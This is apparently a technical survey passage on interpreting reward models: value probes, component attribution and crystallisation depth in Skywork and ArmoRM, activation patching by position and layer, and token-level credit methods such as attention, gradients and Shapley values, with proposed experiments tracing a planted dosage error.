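Much of the work on how judgments develop within a response uses ordinary language models. A value probe predicts from a hidden state whether the model's answer will be correct. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained small two-layer networks as value probes, with a loss like TCRM's smoothness term. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights and found that less than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state were enough for the prediction. They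 call these numbers "value neurons".

In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one early layer at a time reduced accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers tested. Zeroing random neurons reduced it only to 74.6%. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may include some with unusually large values, and removing those could disrupt a model for other reasons.

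The same study trained probes to predict how much each paragraph raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer. In one example, a single neuron's activation dropped exactly where the reasoning went wrong. This is close to what a probe at token 450 would be meant to detect. But the researchers trained and tested their probes only on paragraphs that changed the estimated chance of success by more than 30 percentage points, so the results don't show that the probes can find a mistake among the many paragraphs that change it little.

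Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested that harder task on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted each failed solution from many points and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. The failing step is the one after which the model almost never succeeded. No single probe located this step better than a rule that used only the solution's length. The rule works because the failing step typically comes 70% to 75% of the way through the solution.

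Subhnil and colleagues' probes were better at predicting whether the final answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.81. But a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe would need a lead of 0.05 to count as using information from the hidden states, and the probes' lead was smaller than that.

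A probe for planted errors could still work despite these failures. Subhnil and colleagues estimated the failing step from a few restarts, so their labels are noisy, and their probes sometimes read a state from before the end of the step. A researcher who plants an error knows its exact position. A false statement is also a different target from a step that makes recovery unlikely, because a chatbot can state something false and later correct it.

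Probes of ordinary models can also serve as rewards. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, trained a linear classifier on each layer's hidden state at the last token and combined the classifiers' outputs with learned weights. Best-of-n selection using this combined score reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 41.1% to 25.1% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 38.4% to 36.3% for the 13B version. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so a large weight on one layer wouldn't mean that the others lacked the information it used.

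### Probing for an error in the middle of a response

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have probed a scalar reward model's hidden states for a mid-response error at the error, just after it and at the readout token. Existing techniques would suffice, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 would be a good first subject because in the needle test it ranked responses more accurately when the error came late.

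Researchers could start with 2,000 long answers and insert a true statement into one copy of each and a false one into another. The two statements should have the same number of tokens, so that the text after them keeps the same position in both copies. The wording should also be balanced across the data. For example, if "500 mg" is right for one medicine and wrong for another, a probe can't classify the statements from the number alone. Each statement should appear at several depths, from near the start of the response to near the end.

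For every copy, the researchers would save the states from all 32 layers at four tokens: the one before the inserted statement, the last token of the statement, the last token of the next sentence, and the readout token. They would fit a separate probe for each combination of token, layer and depth. Training and test data should share no prompts or statements, and one type of error should appear only in the test data. With 400 test pairs at each depth, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

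The controls would include random labels, a classifier given only the text's length and wording, and a third copy with a reworded but still true statement. Running the same probes on the chat model that the reward model was trained from would show whether preference training strengthened or weakened the evidence of an error. The researchers would also record every copy's score.

| Probe at the error | Probe at the readout token | Ranking by score | Likely explanation |
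|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | Chance | The model doesn't encode the falsehood in a form that a linear probe can read |
| Accurate | Chance | Chance | The model encodes the error, but the information doesn't reach the last token in readable form |
| Accurate | Accurate | Chance | The information reaches the last token, but the reward head doesn't use it |
| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | The score responds to the error |

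The probe on the next sentence would help trace how information about the error reaches the readout token. If that probe fails while the one at the readout token succeeds, the readout token may be attending directly to the error. If both succeed, the information may travel through the tokens in between. To confirm a route, the researchers would have to replace the states along it with those from the true copy and check whether the score rises.

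## Which layers build the score

Probes might find evidence of the wrong dose at both token 450 and the readout token, but they can't show how the model turns that evidence into a score. Nadaf's *reward-lens* study, which comes with a free software library for examining reward models, investigates this with two methods, which gave conflicting answers. One divides the score among the layers that contributed to it at the readout token. The other replaces some of the model's activations with those from a different response and measures how much the score changes.

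Nadaf tested two 32-layer reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (the scalar model in the needle test) and ArmoRM. ArmoRM scores a response on 19 objectives and combines the results with weights that depend on the prompt. The test data were about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

### Splitting the score into contributions

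Call the vectors that the first layer's attention step and MLP add to the readout token's running total a_1 and m_1, those from the second layer a_2 and m_2, and so on. If h_0 is the token's starting vector, its hidden state after 32 layers is

h_last = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_32 + m_32)

Multiplying a sum by the reward direction w gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding up the results, so the score w · h_last + b becomes

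r = w · h_0 + Σ (w · a_k + w · m_k) + b, summed over layers k = 1 to 32

Each term is one component's contribution, and Nadaf calls the method component attribution. Both responses in a pair normally end with the same token, so the first term cancels out of the score gap, as does the constant b. The gap is then a sum of 64 differences. If the last MLP contributes 4.0 points to the chosen response's score and 1.5 to the rejected one's, it accounts for 2.5 points of the gap.

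These models normalise the last hidden state, dividing it by its overall size, before applying the reward head. Nadaf leaves this step out of the individual contributions but keeps it when computing the actual score. For a single response, normalising mostly rescales all the contributions together. But the two hidden states in a pair can differ in size, so the 64 differences may not add up exactly to the actual gap in score.

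### Crystallisation depth

Stopping the sum after layer k gives the score the reward head would produce from the readout token's state at that depth:

r_k = w · h_k + b

Nadaf calls this the reward lens. It is like reading the score at earlier tokens, except that the layer changes and the token stays the same. For a preference pair, the quantity of interest is the preferred response's lead after each layer, which is its r_k minus the other response's r_k.

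The crystallisation depth is the first layer at which the lead reaches half its final size, with the same sign, expressed as a fraction of the model's depth. On helpfulness pairs, Skywork's average final lead was 6.4 points and its average crystallisation depth was 0.90. A pair with exactly these values would reach half its final lead, 3.2 points, at about layer 29 of 32 (0.90 × 32 = 28.8). The last few layers would add the other half.

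The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the depth for each kind of pair, and the mean size of the final lead. The two models score on very different scales, so their leads aren't comparable.

| Kind of pair | Skywork depth | Skywork lead | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
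| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

Skywork's lead forms in late layers for every kind of pair. ArmoRM's forms in earlier layers on average, and the depth varies much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's 19 objectives and its prompt-dependent weights.

The way Nadaf measured the depth may explain part of the difference. Crystallisation depth is the depth at which the lead first passes the halfway mark, even if it later falls back. When the final lead is small, random fluctuations in early layers can pass that mark. ArmoRM's results fit this explanation, because its average depth rises steadily with its average lead, from 0.64 at a lead of 0.02 to 0.78 at a lead of 0.10. Four averages are too few to confirm the explanation, but comparing pairs with large and small leads would test it.

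ArmoRM also has no single reward direction, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 directions. ArmoRM itself weights them differently for each prompt, so the lens follows an approximation of its score. Some of the variation between pairs could come from prompts where the approximation is poor.

### The last MLPs

Nadaf also ranked the components for each pair by the size of their contributions and counted how often each one was in the top ten. A component chosen at random from the 64 would be in the top ten for about 31 of 200 pairs. Skywork's last MLP was in the top ten for 199 of the 200 helpfulness pairs, the second-to-last MLP for 196 and the third-to-last for 186. The results for safety and correctness were similar.

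ArmoRM's last MLP was among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 pairs of each kind, but the model's other contributions were more spread out. On safety pairs, the second most frequent component in the top ten was the MLP in the 13th layer, and the third was an attention step in the 31st. Nadaf concludes that, by this measure, the last three MLPs supply the reward signal in both models, but the results support this more clearly for Skywork.

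The last MLPs have high contributions partly because of their position. Only normalisation and the reward head use the last MLP's output at the readout token, so that output can affect the score only through the part that lies along w. An early layer can also affect the score indirectly, by writing information that later layers use. That information can lie in any direction, and component attribution does not count its indirect effect as part of the early layer's contribution.

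Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the reward direction is (1, 0). Layer 10 sets the second number to 5 for a correct dose and −5 for a wrong one, and the last MLP copies the second number into the first. The reward lens shows no gap between the two doses until the last layer. Attribution assigns the whole 10-point gap to the last MLP, even though layer 10 detected the error and there would be no gap without it.

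A reward model with a late crystallisation depth may still detect an error in an early layer and convert that evidence into a score only in its last layers. Sadeghi and Becker's probes found similarly early evidence in a chat model, where they could read truthfulness from an early layer.

### Activation patching

Component attribution describes what each part adds during a normal run. Activation patching tests what happens when a researcher changes one part:

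1. Run the model on both responses and save the activations.
2. Run it again on one response, but replace one component's output with the output saved from the other.
3. Let the later layers continue from the altered state, and record how much the score changes.

Nadaf ran the reward model on the chosen response but replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected response. If the score falls, the original output was necessary for the high score. The reverse swap, from chosen to rejected, tests whether one component is sufficient to raise the score. A third version replaces the output with zeros.

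The patching results for Skywork's helpfulness pair were very different from its attribution results:

| Rank | By contribution | Points | By patching effect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last MLP | 5.60 | First MLP | 30.31 |
| 2 | Second-to-last MLP | 1.90 | Second MLP | 11.53 |
| 3 | Third-to-last MLP | 0.91 | First attention step | 6.09 |

The late MLPs that contributed most had almost no effect when Nadaf swapped their outputs. The pattern was less extreme for Skywork's correctness pair, where the largest effects came from attention steps in the 12th, 10th and 15th layers.

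Nadaf ranked all 64 components by attribution and by patching effect, then computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlations for Skywork were −0.445 on helpfulness, −0.255 on correctness and −0.067 on safety, an average of −0.256. For ArmoRM they were −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075, an average of −0.027. Attribution did not predict patching effects in either model, and in Skywork the components with larger contributions tended to have smaller patching effects.

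Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, the first pair of its kind in the data. Nadaf reports that patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, so testing all 695 pairs would have taken about two weeks for each model. The 64 components also aren't independent observations. If contributions generally grow with depth while patching effects shrink, this pattern alone could produce most of a negative correlation.

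### Explanations for the disagreement

Nadaf's explanation is redundancy. Several components may supply the same information, so others compensate when a late MLP's output changes. The early layers have no such backup, because all later layers depend on their output. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes this redundancy plausible, arguing that ordinary language models recall facts through overlapping processes spread across many layers.

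Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, however, because no later layer can compensate for a change to it. If its output at the readout token accounts for 5.60 points of the gap, replacing it with the output from the rejected response's readout token should change the score by roughly 5.60 points, apart from the effect of normalisation.

Nadaf also showed that changes at this depth do affect the score. He added directions for six concepts, such as agreement and formality, to the readout token's state, by default after the last layer. For Skywork, the effect on the score was 2.8 to 3.0 times the direction's cosine similarity with w for all six concepts, as expected when only normalisation and the reward head remain. Similarly, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty in five reward models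 by removing directions from the last hidden state.

The last MLP's near-zero effect more likely comes from how Nadaf's software handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position from the start of the text and stops when the shorter text ends. If the rejected text has 300 tokens and the chosen one has 400, the software replaces the first 300 positions and leaves the last 100 unchanged, including the chosen response's readout token. Replacing the last MLP's output at the other positions can't affect the score, because no later step uses it. If the rejected text is longer, the readout token instead receives an activation from somewhere in the middle of that text.

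The same procedure may inflate the effects of early layers. The two responses use different words, so position 200 might be "dose" in one and "however" in the other. Replacing the first MLP's output at every shared position therefore mixes information about two unrelated words at each token. The resulting effect of 30.31 points is almost five times the average lead on helpfulness pairs. If the swap only made the model treat the chosen response like the rejected one, the score should change by about the size of the lead. The much larger change suggests that the swap disrupted the model's processing of the text.

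*Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that process speech. Swapping the state only at the position where the model gives its answer changed the output in the expected direction. Swapping the states at all positions changed it less consistently, and sometimes in the opposite direction.

Nadaf's library includes a check that flags swapped activations as unnatural when they lie far from those in normal runs. The comparison with attribution used patching without this check, so repeating it with the check would help show how many of the early effects are real.

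Redundancy remains a reasonable explanation for the middle of the network, and researchers could test it by swapping several components at once. If two MLPs can each compensate for the other, swapping either one should have little effect and swapping both should have a large one. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched ordinary language models one layer at a time and found no layer that restored the right answer. Swapping several layers at once was needed to test whether the processing was spread over many layers or single-layer patching had missed a specific site. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends starting with single layers, because swapping several together can exaggerate their importance.

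### Other interventions on reward models

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) correlated each neuron's activation at the last token with five superficial features of a response: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. In both reward models examined, the neurons most strongly correlated with each feature were mostly in early layers, except for word overlap in one model.

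The researchers then replaced the activations of selected neurons with their median values. This changed some of the models' choices, but overall accuracy on RewardBench rose only slightly, from 88.96% to 89.13% for one model and from 86.68% to 86.80% for the other. They replaced activations in all layers at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from early layers.

These results are compatible with Skywork's late crystallisation, because a model could encode a response's length in an early layer and use it in the score only much later. They also suggest that some information about the whole response reaches the last token in an early layer. When every response ends with the same token, that token starts with the same vector each time, so its state can reflect the response's length only after attention has brought in information from other tokens.

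In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Setting the most active 10% of neurons to zero reduced the harmlessness models' accuracy on safety tasks by an average of 12 points, and the helpfulness models' accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7. Nearly half of the neurons associated with one goal were also associated with the other. When the researchers copied the activations of these shared neurons from the single-goal models into the models trained on both, the two sources pushed the scores in opposite directions. The study shows that neurons can have a causal effect on a reward model's choices, but it doesn't test which part of a response activates them.

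### The claim of a single preference layer

Research on a chatbot seems to contradict the late formation of Skywork's lead. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, concludes that preference tuning acts mainly through a narrow band of middle layers. The experiment used two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer language model: the base version and the version that Meta tuned to follow instructions. Neither is a reward model. Chaudhury took 80 preference pairs and measured how much more probable each version found the chosen response than the rejected one:

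Δ log p = log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)

Chaudhury then copied hidden states from the tuned model into the base model, one layer at a time, and recorded the change in this difference. Copying states in the middle layers had the largest effects. In a separate analysis, Chaudhury tried to predict the effects from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. This analysis used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak predictors' coefficients to zero, and only the ninth layer kept a non-zero coefficient.

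This answers a different question from Nadaf's. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes patching between two inputs in one model from patching between two models on the same input. The first shows where the model processes the difference between the texts, and the second shows where training changed the processing. Tuning could change a chatbot mainly in its middle layers even if a reward model turns its evidence into a score mainly in its last ones.

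The evidence for a single layer is also weaker than it looks, because hidden states in neighbouring layers are similar and LASSO often keeps one of several similar predictors and drops the rest. The ninth layer's coefficient was negative (−0.18), so larger differences between the models at that layer were associated with smaller gains.

The weak effects in late layers are puzzling too. If Chaudhury replaced the states at every token, each swap in effect joined the tuned model's lower layers to the base model's upper layers. A swap after the last layer should then reproduce almost all of the tuned model's behaviour. If the effect there is small, either tuning made little difference to these 80 pairs or the large effects in the middle come partly from joining mismatched layers.

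*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), another study of a chatbot, compared how similar the hidden states were between responses with the same preference label and between responses with different labels. The gap between the two similarities widened steadily with depth, with no peak in the middle layers. The study measured only how the states are arranged and did not intervene on them, but a steady increase fits Skywork's late lead better than a peak at a single middle layer does.

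### Why depth doesn't reveal position

Because the reward lens and component attribution use only the readout token, they can't distinguish between two ways in which Skywork could process the wrong dose at token 450:

- An attention step in layer 6 carries evidence of the error to the readout token. The evidence stays there in a direction that the reward head ignores until the last MLPs convert it into a lower score.
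- The evidence stays at token 450 until layer 28. An attention step then carries it to the readout token, and the last MLPs convert it in the same way.

Both could produce the same lens curve, with a crystallisation depth of about 0.90 and large contributions from the last MLPs. The results could also look the same if the model ignores the middle of the response and the lead comes entirely from the final paragraph.

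Nadaf's patching changes the states at other tokens, but it changes all the shared positions together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Nadaf lists patching at individual token positions as future work.

### Patching by position and layer

Tracing the wrong dose requires matched copies like those proposed for probing, which have the same number of tokens and differ only in the passage about the dose. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches ordinary language models at the positions where two inputs differ, and it likewise excludes pairs with unequal token counts. Matched copies avoid both problems with Nadaf's swaps because the readout tokens line up and most of the words are identical.

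The researcher runs the model on the copy with the wrong dose. After one layer, the researcher replaces the hidden states at one group of tokens with those from the correct copy, and lets the model finish. The result is easiest to read as the share of the score gap that the swap recovers:

recovery = [r(wrong copy, patched) − r(wrong copy)] / [r(correct copy) − r(wrong copy)]

If the correct copy scores 3.0, the wrong copy 1.8 and the patched run 2.7, the swap recovers 0.9 of the 1.2-point gap, or 75%.

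The table shows what a complete result might look like. The numbers in the two middle columns are invented, but the model's design determines those in the first and last columns.

| Tokens swapped | Before layer 1 | After layer 10 | After layer 20 | After layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the dose | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The dose passage | 100% | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| Text after the dose | 0% | 50% | 30% | 0% |
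| Readout token | 0% | 10% | 60% | 100% |

Text before the dose has the same hidden states in both copies at every layer, because attention is causal. Before the first layer, the copies differ only in the dose passage, so swapping it recovers the whole gap. After the last layer, only the readout token affects the score. The informative results come from the layers in between. In this invented example, much of the evidence moves from the dose to the text after it by layer 10, and most of it has reached the readout token by layer 20.

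The fixed values also help detect software errors. In one of the models that *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* tested, patching seemed to restore the right answer equally well at every layer because the software was inserting states from near the end of the network each time. Wrong values in the first or last column of a table would reveal this kind of mistake.

A researcher would learn nothing from swapping the running total at every token after the same layer, because all later layers would then exactly reproduce the correct copy's run. For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) swaps it at only one position, just before the model states its choice.

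Each cell in the table requires another run of the model, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes about patching in general. Testing every token of a 900-token answer at 33 depths would take 29,700 runs. Testing the tokens in four groups reduces this to 132, and the groups that matter can then be divided further.

### What position patching has found elsewhere

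In ordinary language models, the evidence usually moves towards the end of the text in deeper layers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gave models a sentence such as "the linguist will see the student" and had them complete the passive version. Patching worked best at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones. Some shift of this kind is inevitable because the inputs differ only at the subject and the output comes from the final token, so the informative result is the depth at which the shift happens.

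Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used position patching on a task closer to a reward model's, in which language models read a text and then judged whether a human or an AI had written it. To find where fine-tuning had changed the judgment, Laubrock swapped states between versions of the same model from before and after a stage of that training. From about the middle layers onwards, the change transferred only when the swapped states were at positions after the text, not in the text itself. In earlier layers, the text's own states contributed in one of the two models. The results were similar when models judged whether negated statements were true, although in one of four models the statement's own states contributed strongly in earlier layers.

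If reward models work the same way, correcting the states at token 450 after the middle layers would do little to raise the score, because later tokens would already carry the evidence. But Laubrock's prompts asked a question after the text, so the models had several more tokens to form a judgment. A reward model usually has only a few formatting tokens after the response, so the evidence may stay at the response tokens until later layers. Laubrock also compared versions of a model, whereas the dose experiment compares two texts.

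The closest work on a reward model is *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, which studied a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The study trained sparse autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features each, and used a fast approximation to patching to estimate how much each feature at each position affected the score. It then removed the 300 most important features one at a time to measure their actual effects. Removing a feature for the phrase "I don't know" raised one chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

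The method could be used to trace an error through a response, but the study used it to find which features the model rewards or penalises. The study's pairs were ordinary chosen and rejected responses with the largest score gaps, and its own test prompts were under 100 tokens. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have patched a scalar reward model by position and layer on long texts that differ in one passage.

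In a test of Skywork, researchers could place the same wrong dose at tokens 100, 450 and 850 and produce a table for each. They would need to report recovery in points as well as percentages, because when an error hardly changes the score, dividing by the gap turns small fluctuations into large percentages. If evidence of the early error reaches the text that follows but fades before the readout token, the model is losing the information on the way. If swapping the readout token's state in a middle layer recovers the same share of the gap for all three positions, but the gap is smaller for the earlier errors, the loss happens before that layer. Patching earlier layers could then narrow down where.

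## Attribution to tokens

Attribution methods divide a response's score among its tokens or sentences, much as Nadaf's component attribution divides it among layers. Unlike patching by position and layer, they don't require a corrected copy of the response. Ideally, the sentence with the wrong dose would receive a large negative share. But most of this research aims to speed up reinforcement learning by rewarding some tokens more than others, and few studies check whether the shares identify real errors.

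### How the methods divide a score

Call the share that a token or sentence i receives its credit, c_i. Attention-based credit takes the shares from the readout token's attention:

c_i = α_i · r

Here α_i is the readout token's attention to token i in the last layer, averaged over attention heads and rescaled so that the weights for the response sum to one. The method assumes that a token matters in proportion to this attention. But the weight measures only how much of a token's vector the readout token takes in, and that vector may be at right angles to the reward direction. By the last layer, a full stop may also hold information from the sentence before it, so the method can credit the full stop for the sentence's contribution.

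Gradient methods measure how the score responds to a small change in a token's starting vector, e_i:

c_i = ∇_i r · (e_i − e_null)

The gradient ∇_i r is the direction in which changing e_i raises the score fastest, and e_null is the vector of a neutral token, such as padding. One forward and one backward pass give the credit for every token. The formula assumes that the score changes linearly as token i's vector moves from e_i to e_null.

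Integrated gradients avoid that assumption. The researcher starts with a text made only of neutral tokens, moves all the vectors step by step to their real values, and averages the gradient along the way:

c_i = (e_i − e_null) · (average of ∇_i r along the path)

The credits then add up to the difference between the response's score and the neutral text's score. The method typically takes a few dozen passes through the model, and the intermediate vectors don't correspond to any real text.

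Removing one passage at a time is more direct:

c_i = r(response) − r(response without i)

This measures a real change in the score, but only with the rest of the response in place.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the sentences to an empty response in a random order and recording how much each one changes the score when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

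c_i = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of other sentences

N is the number of sentences, |S| is the number of sentences in the set S, and v(S) is the score of a response that contains only those sentences. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sentences in S come before i. The credits add up to the full score, sentences with identical effects get equal credit, and a sentence that never changes the score gets none. A response with 40 sentences has about a trillion sets, so researchers have to approximate the credits.

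### An error stated twice

Suppose the answer about the medicine gives the wrong dose at token 450 and repeats it at token 700. It scores 1.0 as written, 1.2 if a researcher removes either sentence alone, and 3.0 if the researcher removes both. Together, the two sentences lower the score by 2.0 points.

Removing one sentence at a time gives each a credit of 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so together they account for only 0.4 of the 2.0-point drop. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the sentences can be added. The first sentence added lowers the score from 3.0 to 1.2, and the second lowers it from 1.2 to 1.0. Each sentence comes first in half the orders, so its credit is the average of −1.8 and −0.2, or −1.0.

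To compare the gradient methods, suppose each sentence can fade smoothly from absent (0) to fully present (1), and that the score follows

r = 3 − 1.8x − 1.8y + 1.6xy

where x and y say how far each sentence is present. This reproduces all four scores. With both sentences present, the gradient for x is −1.8 + 1.6 = −0.2. If x and y rise together from 0 to 1, the average gradient is −1.8 + 0.8 = −1.0. For attention-based credit, suppose the readout token gives each sentence 4% of its attention.

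| Method | Credit at token 450 | Credit at token 700 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Gradient | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Removal, one at a time | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Shapley value | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Someone who relied on single removals might conclude that the reward model barely responds to the wrong dose. Someone who relied on Shapley values might expect a gain of 1.0 from fixing one sentence, when the real gain is 0.2. No single number per sentence can express both facts. The missing quantity is the interaction between the sentences:

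interaction = r(both) − r(first only) − r(second only) + r(neither)

Here it is 1.0 − 1.2 − 1.2 + 3.0 = 1.6. Testing every pair in a 40-sentence answer takes 780 extra runs, which is practical for one response.

Shapley values can also assign a negative value to a correct sentence. Suppose one sentence gives the right dose, another gives the wrong one, and the reward model penalises only the contradiction. The score is 1.0 with both sentences and 3.0 otherwise. Each sentence then gets a Shapley value of −1.0, although only one is false.

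### Credit depends on where zero is

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, because the constant b shifts them all without changing any ranking. Attention-based credit multiplies by the score, so the shift changes the credit each token receives. If b were 2 points lower, the answer would score −1.0, and every token's credit would change from positive to negative.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a milder version of this problem with Shapley values because it defines the score of an empty response as zero. In a response of 40 sentences, adding 4 points to the score of every non-empty response would add 0.1 to each sentence's credit, enough to turn a slightly negative credit positive. Using the reward model's actual score for an empty response instead removes the problem, because the added constant cancels.

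### Attention-based credit and its successors

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced attention-based credit as a way to train chatbots. The chatbot receives part of the reward at each token instead of all of it at the end of the response. The parts add up to the original reward, and the researchers prove that a chatbot optimal under the new rewards is also optimal under the original one.

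The same argument applies to any fixed set of shares that sums to one, including shares that favour irrelevant tokens. Better training is therefore weak evidence that the credit goes to the right tokens. In the dialogue experiment of Chan and colleagues, the average reward during training was 5.78 with a single final reward, 6.44 with the reward spread evenly over the tokens, and 6.55 with attention-based credit. Even spreading accounted for most of the gain. Attention-based credit had a clearer advantage in writing positive film reviews, where it scored 8.32, compared with 7.21 for the single reward and 6.60 for even spreading.

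The researchers also point out that attention weights are never negative, so every token in a response receives credit with the same sign. If a good passage and a bad passage both attract attention, the method treats them alike.

Cao and colleagues found that attention-based credit tends to concentrate near the end of a response. In their example, a film review says that some scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "powerful and moving story". Attention gives the final full stop substantial credit and important earlier words almost none. Shapley values give "moving" +4.0 and make every word of "disturbing to sit through" negative, though "sit" gets −1.8 and "disturbing" only −0.5. The scorer was a sentiment classifier, and single words matter more to sentiment than they would to a judgment about facts.

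Cao and colleagues reduce the computation needed for Shapley values by grouping tokens into units (phrases or sentences) and using Owen values, an approximation that adds or removes neighbouring units together. The number of runs then grows with the square of the number of units. They replace each missing unit with blank space, which may itself disturb the reward model, as large amounts of whitespace do in ordinary language models. They acknowledge that the method assumes a reward model can meaningfully score partial text.

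An AI judge compared a chatbot trained with Shapley credit to one trained with attention-based credit. It preferred the Shapley chatbot's summaries in 60.3% of comparisons and its answers to instructions in 54.9%. But training results vary between studies. Chan and colleagues found that spreading the reward evenly across tokens worked better than giving it all at the end, while Cao and colleagues found the opposite on the same kind of dialogue data (6.17 for even spreading against 6.93 for a single final reward).

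Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, used two general explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. Both mask different sets of tokens, score each version, and fit a simple formula to the scores:

g = φ_0 + Σ φ_i · z_i

Here z_i is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is masked, and φ_i is the credit assigned to that token. SHAP weights the masked versions so that the credits approximate Shapley values. The formula only adds up separate effects, so it has no term for interactions, such as the one between two statements of the same error.

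The results were mixed. On HH-RLHF, a chatbot trained with SHAP credit beat the starting chatbot in 54.0% of comparisons, against 51.4% with attention-based credit and 48.7% with a single final reward. On UltraFeedback, SHAP came last of the three with 53.8%, and attention came first with 61.4%. Koo and colleagues convert the credits into positive shares before training, so a harmful token gets a small share of the reward instead of a penalty. In their example, nearly all the methods still give weight to the ending token. They suspect this is because the score is read at that token during training.

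Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that single tokens are too small a unit for assigning credit, because each token's share then picks up noise from the reward model. They replace one sentence at a time with alternative versions, record how the score changes, and use the changes to divide the reward among sentences. They then divide each sentence's share among its tokens. Replacing a sentence, rather than leaving it blank, keeps the response readable. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the resulting chatbot won 51.5% and lost 38.0% against one trained with attention-based credit. Its lead over one trained with Shapley credit was smaller.

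Other researchers also use attention, but take it from the chatbot that writes the response. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives extra credit to tokens that strongly influence later ones, and *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) uses attention from the middle third of the chatbot's layers. These attention weights may show which tokens shaped the chatbot's answer, but they contain no information about how a reward model reached its score.

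### Gradients and a shuffling test

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient formula to divide a process reward model's score for each step among that step's tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48.0% on seven maths tests when trained only on whether its final answers were correct, 50.6% when step scores were added, and 53.8% when the step scores were divided among tokens.

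The choice of neutral token affected accuracy considerably. Padding gave the 53.8%, an all-zero vector 51.4%, and the end-of-response token 50.3%, slightly worse than not dividing the step scores at all. Wu and colleagues suggest that inserting an end marker gives the reward model information about whether the response is complete. The size of each token's effect was also more useful than its direction, though someone looking for an error needs the direction. Accuracy fell to 52.6% when they rewarded tokens that raised the score and penalised those that lowered it.

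Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, tested the same gradient method with a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They trained a Qwen3 chatbot with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and normally adjusts every token of a response by the same amount. Their own method, DATC, combines the reward model's gradient with the chatbot's word probabilities to estimate d_t, how much the score would rise if token t became more likely. The weight for each token is

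w_t = T · exp(A · d_t / τ) / Σ exp(A · d_k / τ)

where T is the number of tokens, A is how far the response's score is above or below the group's average, and τ limits how uneven the weights can be. In a good response, tokens that help the score get more reinforcement. In a bad one, tokens that hurt it get more suppression.

| Credit rule | Average reward | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
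|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all tokens | 10.87 | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| Gradient method of Wu and colleagues | 10.96 | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| Differences between successive early scores | 6.14 | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 10.73 | 32.6 | 27.0 |

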